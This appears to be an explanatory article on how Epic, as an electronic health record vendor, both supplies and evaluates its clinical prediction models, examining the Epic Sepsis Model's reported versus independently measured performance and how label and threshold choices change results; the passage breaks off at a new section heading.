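# When the Company That Sells a Clinical AI Tool Also Measures How Well It Works

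## How one company comes to supply the record, the tool and the measurements

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that hospital clinicians use to record care, read results, place orders and see alerts. Because it already holds the patient data, it is also the easiest place to run a predictive model, a program that uses those data to estimate what will happen to a patient next. Many hospitals get these models from the company that sold them the EHR. More recently, they have also begun to get generative tools from that company, which summarise records and draft messages.

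Epic Systems is the main example of a vendor that supplies the health record, the clinical tool and the evidence that the tool works. It held 41.3% of the inpatient electronic health record market in 2025 and stores more than 325 million patient records, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, then offers them to its other customers. It also writes the model briefs, which describe the models and report their performance.

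The running example here is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis early. Epic released version 1 of its model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

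### How a sepsis score runs inside the record

An EHR has two main parts, a database that stores the information and a client that displays it. According to Erkin Otles's *Healthcare AI Infrastructure Overview*, Epic's live database is called Chronicles, and its client, which runs on the hospital's computers, is called Hyperspace. A predictive model takes values from the database and returns a number for the client to display.

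*Using Nebula for Predictive Model Implementation*, a guide from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes how a model on Nebula, Epic's cloud platform, scores patients using data from their records. A hospital analyst builds a report with one row per patient and one column for each value the model needs, such as age or current heart rate. A batch job runs the report at a fixed interval, often every 15 minutes, and sends it to Nebula. The model's code runs there and returns a score for each patient, which Epic files in the record. Clinicians can see the score as a column in a patient list, or the hospital can use it to trigger a pop-up advisory.

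A patient who reaches the emergency department with a fever at noon gets a first sepsis score, between 0 and 100, within minutes, then a new one every 15 minutes as staff chart new observations. A full day in hospital produces up to 96 scores. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient had 93 scores at the University of Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the median stay lasted about five hours.

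Both Epic's own models and those that hospitals write can take this route. Epic's Seth Hain told This Week Health that the company offers a library of ready-made models and the platform that runs them. Otles describes another approach, used for a Michigan model for *C. difficile* infection that runs on a Windows machine inside the hospital's own network. Early each morning, the model pulls data from the research warehouse and computes predictions, which a separate program passes into Chronicles.

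### The measurement chain

The process from bedside to contract has seven steps. At each step, someone has write access, meaning they can create or change the scores, labels, logs or code that an evaluation depends on.

1. Clinicians record care. A nurse enters a temperature, a laboratory system files a blood count, a doctor orders antibiotics. Hospital staff write these entries whoever supplies the software. The EHR vendor designs the fields and maintains the database; a third party normally works from a copy.

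2. Someone assigns a label, the rule that decides, for the purpose of evaluation, which patients had sepsis and when it began. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that a computer can apply to stored records. It requires a suspected infection, which they inferred from a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, together with new organ dysfunction. When the vendor runs the evaluation, its staff choose the rule and write the code. When a hospital or university runs it, its own analysts do so and can publish what they wrote.

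3. The system logs a score. On Epic's cloud the vendor controls the hosting and, for its own models, the model code. The hospital's analysts control which columns go in and how often the job runs. A hospital that hosts a model itself, as Michigan did for *C. difficile*, holds the code too and can keep its own log of every prediction.

4. An alert fires if the score passes the alert threshold. Epic gives guidance on where to set the threshold, but the hospital sets it and builds the alert. It can also choose silent running, in which the system stores scores without showing them to anyone. That makes for a cleaner test. An alert that doctors see may prompt them to order cultures and antibiotics, and those same orders help to decide who counts as having sepsis.

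5. Someone matches scores to labels and computes a report. The vendor does this for its model brief, and it can also supply the hospital's dashboard, through testing software of the kind that Epic announced in 2024. If the hospital holds the step, its own statisticians write the code. In the study by Wong and colleagues each of the four health systems analysed its own patients, and only the results were pooled.

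6. Someone makes a claim. Epic (2018) told readers of its website that Ochsner Health System, a customer, had significantly reduced adverse events in a 90-day pilot of a model that predicts deterioration. The vendor chooses the wording and the example in such an article. In a journal the investigators choose them, and reviewers and editors can object.

7. The hospital buys or renews. The decision belongs to the hospital, though it may rest entirely on what the vendor produced earlier. In 2020 KLAS Research, a firm that surveys buyers of health software, reported that most of Epic's AI customers used prebuilt models and received technical support for testing, validation and deployment.

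Even when one company supplies everything, the hospital still writes the chart, sets the alert and signs the contract. The vendor controls the label, the scoring code, the report and the claim, which largely determine the published number. Write access shows what an arrangement permits, but separate evidence is needed to show that anyone has used it to improve a result.

### What the report measures

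Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis under the chosen label, and counts a patient as flagged if any score during the stay passed the threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 60 of 150, or 40%. A nurse answering the alerts mostly notices the PPV, because three in five alerts are false.

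PPV falls when the condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 20 cases among the 1,000 patients, the model flags 12 patients with sepsis and 98 without, and the PPV drops to 11%. The example in the table is generous, because only 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might flag 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis, but also 270 of the 900 without it. Sensitivity would then rise to 80%, while specificity would fall to 70% and PPV to 23%.

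The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. In 48,600 of them (60 × 810), the patient with sepsis is above the threshold and the other is below it, so the model has ranked them correctly. In 3,600 (40 × 90), it has ranked them the wrong way round. In the other 37,800, both patients are on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which has the higher score. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.54 to 0.96.

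A hospital cannot tell from a good AUROC how many false alerts to expect, so *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, asks for sensitivity and PPV at the thresholds clinicians would use. The AUROC is also easy to misread. An outside test of Epic's first model found an AUROC of 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* described this result as correct sorting "63% of the time". The 63% is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score, not the share of patients it classified correctly.

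### Whose patients, and whose test

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the data or hospitals used to develop it. External validation uses patients from outside those data. Local validation uses patients of the hospital that will run the model, so it is usually external. But Epic recommends tuning version 2 of the sepsis model on at least 35,000 of the hospital's own encounters, Patel and colleagues report. A fair local test then needs patients who arrived after the tuning, and Wong and colleagues used such patients.

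Local testing is worthwhile because the same threshold can perform very differently in two populations. Patel and colleagues compare results at a threshold of 45 from two studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the risk of death. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity was 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among adults aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States.

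All three terms describe the patients, not who did the measuring, so independence has to be established separately. A vendor can carry out an external validation at a customer's hospital, and a hospital can carry out a local one using the vendor's label and software.

### Structural conflict of interest

A structural conflict of interest exists when the party judging a product gains from a favourable verdict, whatever its intentions. The idea comes from medical ethics. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the integrity of research. The conflict exists whether or not the money sways anybody, so identifying one does not imply that anyone has acted improperly.

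The committee wrote that definition with physicians and researchers in mind. For a vendor that tests its own model, the primary interest is an accurate account of performance and the secondary interest is the sale, which is legitimate. The committee also considered two objections that a vendor might raise. One is that critics should examine its motives, but outsiders can rarely establish motives, and trying to do so is intrusive. The other is that critics should check whether its results are right, but many people who depend on the results cannot judge that, and those who can may do so only after harm has occurred.

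A definition can favour a company's product without fraud, which requires deliberate deception. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan test, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

An evaluator with nothing to sell can also make honest mistakes. Researchers often build a model on data that have been copied one or more times, while the live model reads directly from Chronicles. Otles and his colleagues found that small differences between the two data sources can lower performance, an effect they call infrastructure shift.

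A model may also fail to transfer to new patients. Epic's first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The vendor's figure may have been right for the hospitals where the vendor measured it. Tuning the model to a new hospital may fix this problem, but the conflict of interest remains if the vendor also evaluates the tuned model.

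A gap between a vendor's figure and an outsider's does not by itself show what caused it. Evidence from other products suggests that it matters who runs the test. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials. The odds that a trial showed benefit were 4.35 times as high when the system's own developers had run it (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 11.44). Developers may publish fewer failures or overstate successes, or they may get better results because they know best how their system works and how to fit it into clinical decisions. The trials could not separate these explanations. The paper counted a trial as developer-run if its authors had built the system, whether or not they had anything to sell.

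*Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for fungal infections, notes that tests run by developers show how a tool performs when experts use it, and that the errors return when ordinary staff take over. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, industry-funded studies had a higher pooled sensitivity than the others (0.94 against 0.89) but a lower specificity (0.86 against 0.90), with overlapping confidence intervals, which is weak evidence for any general rule about funding. EHR vendors are not unusual in testing what they sell. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* classed only 50 of 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images as independent of the manufacturer.

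### The case for the vendor as measurer

There are good reasons to let the vendor do some of this work. It knows how its database stores a blood pressure or an antibiotic order, and acquiring that knowledge takes a lot of work. Otles found that an analyst needed a good deal of time to build and check each column of a model's input report, which is partly why his team cut one model from thousands of candidate variables to about ten. Hain made the same argument for Epic's testing software in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*, saying that data mapping is the most time-consuming part of validation and that the software would spare each hospital from doing it. Without the vendor's help, a small hospital with no data scientists may well do no testing.

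A vendor also has a reputation to protect. It sells to the same hospitals year after year, and a model that fails in public could damage its much larger business. I expect this to discourage crude exaggeration.

It is less effective against a favourable choice of label or test population, which customers may never notice. Epic's model briefs require a customer login, and a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole EHR because one model performs worse than expected.

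The arguments from knowledge and cost are stronger, but they mostly concern the mapping of data. They give a hospital reason to accept the vendor's help in extracting scores and outcomes, but much less reason to let the vendor choose the label or write the conclusion. In comments that Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021, Singh praised Epic for letting outside developers run their models in its EHR. He also thought Epic's own models needed more scrutiny because the company both owned the app store and made some of the apps. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* describes a workshop on medical imaging whose participants similarly thought that industry should produce the early evidence and independent hospital staff should test the tool in use.

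## The first Epic sepsis model: the vendor's figures and the outside tests

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, recorded between 2013 and 2015. By June 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That month, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent validation. Their figure for its performance was well below Epic's.

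### How Epic built the model

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. A model of this kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the patient's values for the inputs, which include age and other demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The b's are weights that the developers estimate from past patients. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure favors small weights, which reduces the influence of chance patterns in the training data. The score is the estimated probability of sepsis as a percentage, so a score of 6, the threshold in two of the outside tests below, nominally means a 6% risk.

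Epic estimated the weights from past patients, using billing codes to class each one as having sepsis or not. It dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Andrew Wong, first author of the Michigan study, told MedCity News (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021) that such a model learns "which patients will be billed for sepsis", who are not always the patients who meet clinical criteria for it.

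The onset rule matters as much as the codes. If a patient deteriorates at 8 a.m., the score passes the threshold at 1 p.m., and the patient receives antibiotics at 2 p.m., the alert is an hour early under Epic's rule but five hours late under a rule based on the patient's condition.

An Epic spokesperson later told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the company chose its label because Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the model and sepsis has no single accepted definition. The Sepsis-3 consensus definition appeared in February 2016, after the last of the training data, so this is a fair account of the original decision, but it does not explain why Epic kept the label until 2022.

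Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites in its model brief. Patel and colleagues note that the company gave no central estimate for this interval.

### Colorado: a first test with an Epic co-author

Wong and colleagues date the model's release to 2018, but University of Colorado Health licensed it in 2017 and was running it that summer. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the early warning score that the health system's nurses already filed by hand. One of the paper's nine authors worked for Epic. The study covered 8,206 hospitalizations at five hospitals and counted a hospitalization as a sepsis case if it had any diagnosis code for sepsis, as 18% did.

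Epic's model did better than the older score, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. At a threshold of 5 on both scales, its sensitivity was 66% against 61%, and its PPV was 44% against 33%. Still, its AUROC was slightly below Epic's own range, even though the label was of the same general kind. The model may have lost some performance simply because the patients were new.

The PPV of 44% depended heavily on how common sepsis was under this label. The published figures imply a specificity of about 81%. If only 7% of hospitalizations had involved sepsis, as in the later Michigan study, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 21%.

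The model did less well on timing. Its score reached 5 a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn the patient's blood for a lactate test, which clinicians use when they suspect sepsis. Staff in the hospital's own sepsis programme may therefore already have known about many of these patients. Bennett and colleagues point out that the model was not running in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

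### The Michigan study

Singh, who helped lead the study, chaired a committee that oversaw the use of machine learning at Michigan's health system, which had licensed Epic's model. He had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The team examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it met either of two definitions. The first was the set of criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for sepsis surveillance. The second required both a diagnosis code and clinical evidence, namely two signs of systemic inflammation, such as a fast heart rate, and one sign of organ dysfunction, with all three signs occurring within six hours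 of one another. In total, 2,552 hospitalizations, or about 7%, met at least one definition.

The researchers also excluded scores that came too late to help, so the model got no credit if a patient's score first rose after a clinician had intervened, the University of Michigan explained. Late scores can make the model look better than it is because antibiotics were among its inputs, so a doctor's decision to treat could itself raise the score. In a stricter test at the same university, which used only data from before any treatment or medical test, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

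The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). Michigan's hospital had chosen an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the published counts give the following result, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
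| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. The positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Among patients the model did not flag, 95% did not have sepsis, only slightly higher than the 93% among all patients.

Singh estimated that staff would have to evaluate eight patients for each case of sepsis if they responded only to a patient's first alert. The paper's estimate for a similar rule was 15. If staff re-evaluated patients each time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described a hospital patient of his with a progressive lung disease that left him short of breath with a rapid heart rate. The system flagged the patient for possible sepsis two or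 three times a day.

### How many missed patients did the model catch?

An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet noticed the problem, so the Michigan team counted the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. The model flagged 183 of them.

Those 183 are 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* and several news reports misreported this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had failed to treat in time, which makes the model look worse than it was. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model did not flag still received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. With the 183, that makes about 860 patients who went without timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about 21% of them.

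This is better than 7%, but to reach it the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or about 38 for each of the 183 patients. The model flagged one-third of all the sepsis patients, while clinicians had treated about two-thirds of them in time without its help.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings at once. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes much of its statement. The company said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up and left out the analysis and tuning that a hospital must do before it deploys the model. It also said that their threshold of 6 was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms.

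The point about the threshold is reasonable advice to hospitals, but it cannot explain the low AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have reduced sensitivity to below 33%, a trade-off Epic acknowledged in the same statement.

Whether tuning would have helped depends on what it involves. If a hospital only rescales the scores so that a 6 corresponds to a 6% risk, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. Refitting the weights to local patients could change the AUROC, and so could correcting an input that the hospital had mapped to the wrong field in its records. Epic did not say publicly how much improvement a customer should expect from such work. If the model needed tuning, the interval of 0.76 to 0.83 was a poor guide to how it would perform on the day a hospital switched it on.

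Epic also argued that, in live use, the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a fair use of the study's data if someone would have acted on those alerts among the thousands of others.

Epic objected to the description of the model as secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and inputs, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. The Michigan team had a slightly different complaint, that the performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Customers could read Epic's figures, but other researchers could not examine them openly.

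Finally, Epic told Pew that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model. It cited the Colorado preprint and work at Prisma Health, a health system in South Carolina, in replies to other outlets. An Epic employee co-wrote the Colorado study, so it did not undercut Michigan's claim to be the first independent validation. The Prisma paper was not published in a journal until 2023.

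### The favourable result from Prisma Health

*Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) reported some of the best published figures for version 1. All five authors worked at Prisma Health. They studied 11,512 inpatient encounters at a 746-bed teaching hospital between January 2018 and July 2019, and the model ran silently at first. The AUROC was 0.834, at the top of Epic's range.

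The hospital chose its threshold, 5, by analysing its own patients' scores, which is part of what Epic said customers should do. Sensitivity was 86.0%, specificity 80.8% and PPV 33.8%. The paper is better known for its finding that deaths fell after the alerts went live than for these figures, but a model with this accuracy would be useful on many wards.

As in Colorado, the sepsis label at Prisma came from diagnosis codes, and 10.2% of encounters had sepsis under it. The label may explain part of the difference between Prisma and Michigan, but the hospital clearly mattered too, because Colorado's AUROC was ten points lower than Prisma's with the same kind of label.

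The Prisma study makes it harder to argue that Epic's range was unattainable. A customer, using its own patients, had reached it.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Epic could fairly have objected that Michigan was a single hospital and might be unusual. In 2023 researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University published results from more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers. They are listed below in order of how common sepsis was.

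| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

None of the nine reached 0.76. At hospital A, the largest, the model was only slightly better than chance.

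The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients. The researchers suggested that this was because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other signs and symptoms of very sick people. The University of Michigan quoted their view that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. If so, the models would be less useful at the hospitals with the most sepsis, which have the most reason to want a warning system.

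The link with the sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B. It is weak among the other seven, where the model did better at hospital E, with a rate of 8.2%, than at hospital H, with 6.5%. With only nine hospitals, all in one network, the study could not separate the effect of the sepsis rate from the effects of other traits that went with it. The study period also covers the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals treated many patients unlike those of 2013 to 2015.

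### Houston's emergency departments

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. Version 2 uses Sepsis-3 as its label. Many hospitals stayed with version 1, and some were still introducing it. Harris Health, the public system in Houston, switched it on in December 2022.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered all 145,885 adult encounters at Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and set onset at the time a patient's organ-dysfunction score rose by two points or more. The alert threshold was 6, as Epic recommended.

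The alert appeared in 7,183 encounters, or 4.9%. Over the whole hospital stay, 5,433 patients met the sepsis definition. The alert appeared for 2,253 of them, giving a sensitivity of 41.5% and a PPV of 31.4%. The researchers' headline figures, a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%, are much lower because they count only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, which occurred in 550 cases.

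The 14.7% has an unusual denominator of 3,730 patients, made up of the 550 with an alert inside the six-hour window and the 3,180 patients with sepsis who never had an alert. Another 1,703 patients had sepsis and an alert outside the window, and the calculation counts them as patients without sepsis. If the denominator had included all 5,433 patients with sepsis, sensitivity would have been 10%.

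The median lead time was zero. In half of the 2,253 encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset. The researchers state that in the other half it came within the six hours before onset. That would be 1,126 patients, which does not match the 550 in their main result. The exact six-hour figures therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that the alert was often late.

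Some of the lateness may have come from how the hospital displayed the alert. It appeared only when someone opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, so a high score could go unseen. Clinicians also saw the alerts throughout the study, so the alerts may have influenced who met the sepsis definition, which could have made the model look better than it was.

Ostermayer and colleagues also compared the model with a simulated random alert and found similar specificity. This is not very informative, because any alert that seldom fires will have high specificity when fewer than 4% of patients have sepsis. The model was clearly better than the random alert on sensitivity and PPV, which matter more here. The random alert had a sensitivity of 1.3% and a PPV of 0.4%.

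The model was also late in a study of 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in another US health system. At a threshold of 8, the top of Epic's recommended range, it classified admissions better than three standard scores did, which partly supports Epic's advice to use a higher threshold. But patients typically reached that threshold 68 minutes after the study's starting point, which was 15 minutes before the first relevant order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The standard score that counts signs of systemic inflammation took seven minutes, and the slowest standard score took 74.

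### What could explain the gap

The best-supported finding is that the model performed poorly at several hospitals. Different research groups using different labels found this, although Singh worked on both the Michigan and the nine-hospital studies. The Houston team was separate, and even the Colorado study, which had an Epic co-author, found performance below Epic's range.

The average size of the shortfall is harder to determine. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), which does not overlap with Epic's interval. Nine of the 11 pooled results came from the nine-hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan. The pool does not include Prisma's result. The review excluded preprints, such as Colorado's, and studies mainly about the effects of an intervention.

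The spread between hospitals is more informative than the average. Heterogeneity in the review was 99.7%, meaning that almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently beside its successor at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The top figure is slightly higher than any Epic had claimed, and it came from outside researchers using a stricter definition of sepsis. Yet at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the PPV was only 7% to 14% across the four systems.

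Performance varied so much between hospitals that results from three sites could not be used to predict how well the model would work at a fourth. Epic could have reported all three results correctly and still left most of its customers with too favourable an impression.

The label is a second likely cause of the gap. A model trained to predict billed sepsis, with onset dated from the clinician's response, should score better when the evaluator uses the same billing codes and dates onset the same way. The University of Michigan wrote that changing the definition and removing the late scores lowered the figure from Epic's range to 0.63. The comparison can't establish that, because the hospital, patients and years also differed.

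Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis was open to criticism, and it suited the product. Singh wrote on Twitter that this was not the usual definition, but he also told people not to mock the company. Hospitals commonly have diagnosis codes in a usable form for every patient, and the Colorado and Prisma researchers, most of whom had nothing to sell, used them too.

None of the outside studies provides evidence that Epic falsified its figures. Showing that would require repeating Epic's evaluation on the patients from its three sites, with the same label and onset rule, and getting a materially different result. The outside teams tested the model on other patients, and most asked a different question. Epic had measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised and billed for, while the Michigan and Houston teams wanted to know whether it would warn those clinicians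 in time.

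## How the choices made in an evaluation change the result

Before reporting a figure, Epic and the outside teams all had to decide which patients had sepsis, how late a score could come and still count, whether to judge the model once per stay or at every score, and how high a score had to be to trigger an alert. Several recent studies have varied one of these choices while keeping the model and the patients the same. In two of them, the AUROC changed by more than the gap between Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 and the 0.63 that Michigan reported in 2021.

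### The label

When an evaluator uses billing codes as the label for sepsis, a model scores best by agreeing with the doctors, even when they are wrong. Suppose a patient has sepsis that nobody recognises. The hospital will not bill for sepsis, so the evaluator counts the patient as not having had it. If the model flags this patient, the evaluator records a false alert, and if the model misses the sepsis too, the evaluator records a correct result.

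Dating onset from the doctor's response, as Epic did for version 1, adds to the problem. If onset is defined as the first antibiotic order, a score can rise because a worried doctor ordered more tests and still count as early when the doctor orders antibiotics an hour later.

A model can predict much of a patient's risk from what hospital staff have chosen to do. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as the charges recorded on the first day. A charge shows that a doctor ordered a test, but not the result. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that used the full record. The study did not look at sepsis.

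Clinical definitions only reduce this problem, because even Sepsis-3 depends on a clinician ordering a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore left out any patient with sepsis who was never treated.

The choice of clinical definition also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. They had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters from the same health system, using Sepsis-3 as the label, and ran it silently from March to August 2024. They then compared its scores with three commonly used sepsis definitions.

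SEP-1 comes from the federal measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis. In the version the team computed, onset is when a patient has at least two signs of systemic inflammation together with organ dysfunction. Under Sepsis-3, the team dated onset from the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. The Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition, requires sustained antibiotic treatment alongside organ dysfunction. Its onset is the earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ dysfunction.

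| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could report the highest AUROC by choosing SEP-1 or the highest PPV by choosing Sepsis-3. PPV depends partly on how many patients meet each definition. Dutta and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. It was 0.24 for Sepsis-3, 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the Adult Sepsis Event. A random score would get a value equal to the sepsis rate, so the baseline is higher for a more common definition. The model scored about 13 times the baseline under SEP-1, eight times under Sepsis-3 and six times under the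 Adult Sepsis Event.

The later a definition placed onset, the higher the AUROC was. This makes sense, because a later onset gives the model more hours of data before the test ends. But three definitions are too few to establish the pattern, and they pick out different patients.

The range of patients in the test made an even larger difference. About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Giving them low scores is fairly easy, and each such patient adds to the number of correctly ranked pairs. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and from 0.85 to 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event. If a vendor quoted the 0.89 to a hospital that planned to use the model only on its wards, the figure would be accurate but misleading.

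Evaluations that use the Sepsis-3 definition can still label patients differently, because it does not specify exactly when sepsis begins. Researchers have variously used the time of organ dysfunction, the time of suspected infection, or whichever came first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues tested all three readings on public intensive care data, with three kinds of model, in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024). The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the reading. Changing the reading shifted the same model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while the best model beat the others by 0.01 to 0.05 within a given reading. The weakest model on the easiest reading scored 0.844, higher than the strongest model on the hardest reading, at 0.829.

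Cohen and colleagues retrained each model for each reading of sepsis onset, so their figures do not isolate the effect of relabelling a finished product. They also excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission to intensive care, so each reading excluded different patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every reading, the weakest model's range shrank from about six points to under two. Most of the onset rule's apparent effect on that model had therefore come from changes in which patients were tested. Evaluators of version 2 face a similar issue, since Epic recommends discarding some scores from the first hour, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied.

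The studies of version 2 all used a definition called Sepsis-3, but the rule differed among them. Wong and colleagues required a worsening of the full organ-dysfunction score, while the Tufts study discussed below used a shorter bedside version of it. A hospital comparing their results would need to know which rule each study used, and it could not learn this from the definition's name.

The standard label for sepsis, Sepsis-3 onset, may also come too late to be useful. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). All eight patients had sepsis, and clinicians may recommend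 early treatment more readily on paper than on a ward. But if the gap is close to seven hours, a model could warn staff three hours before the official onset and still be four hours later than a good clinician would have started treatment.

### The cut-off in time

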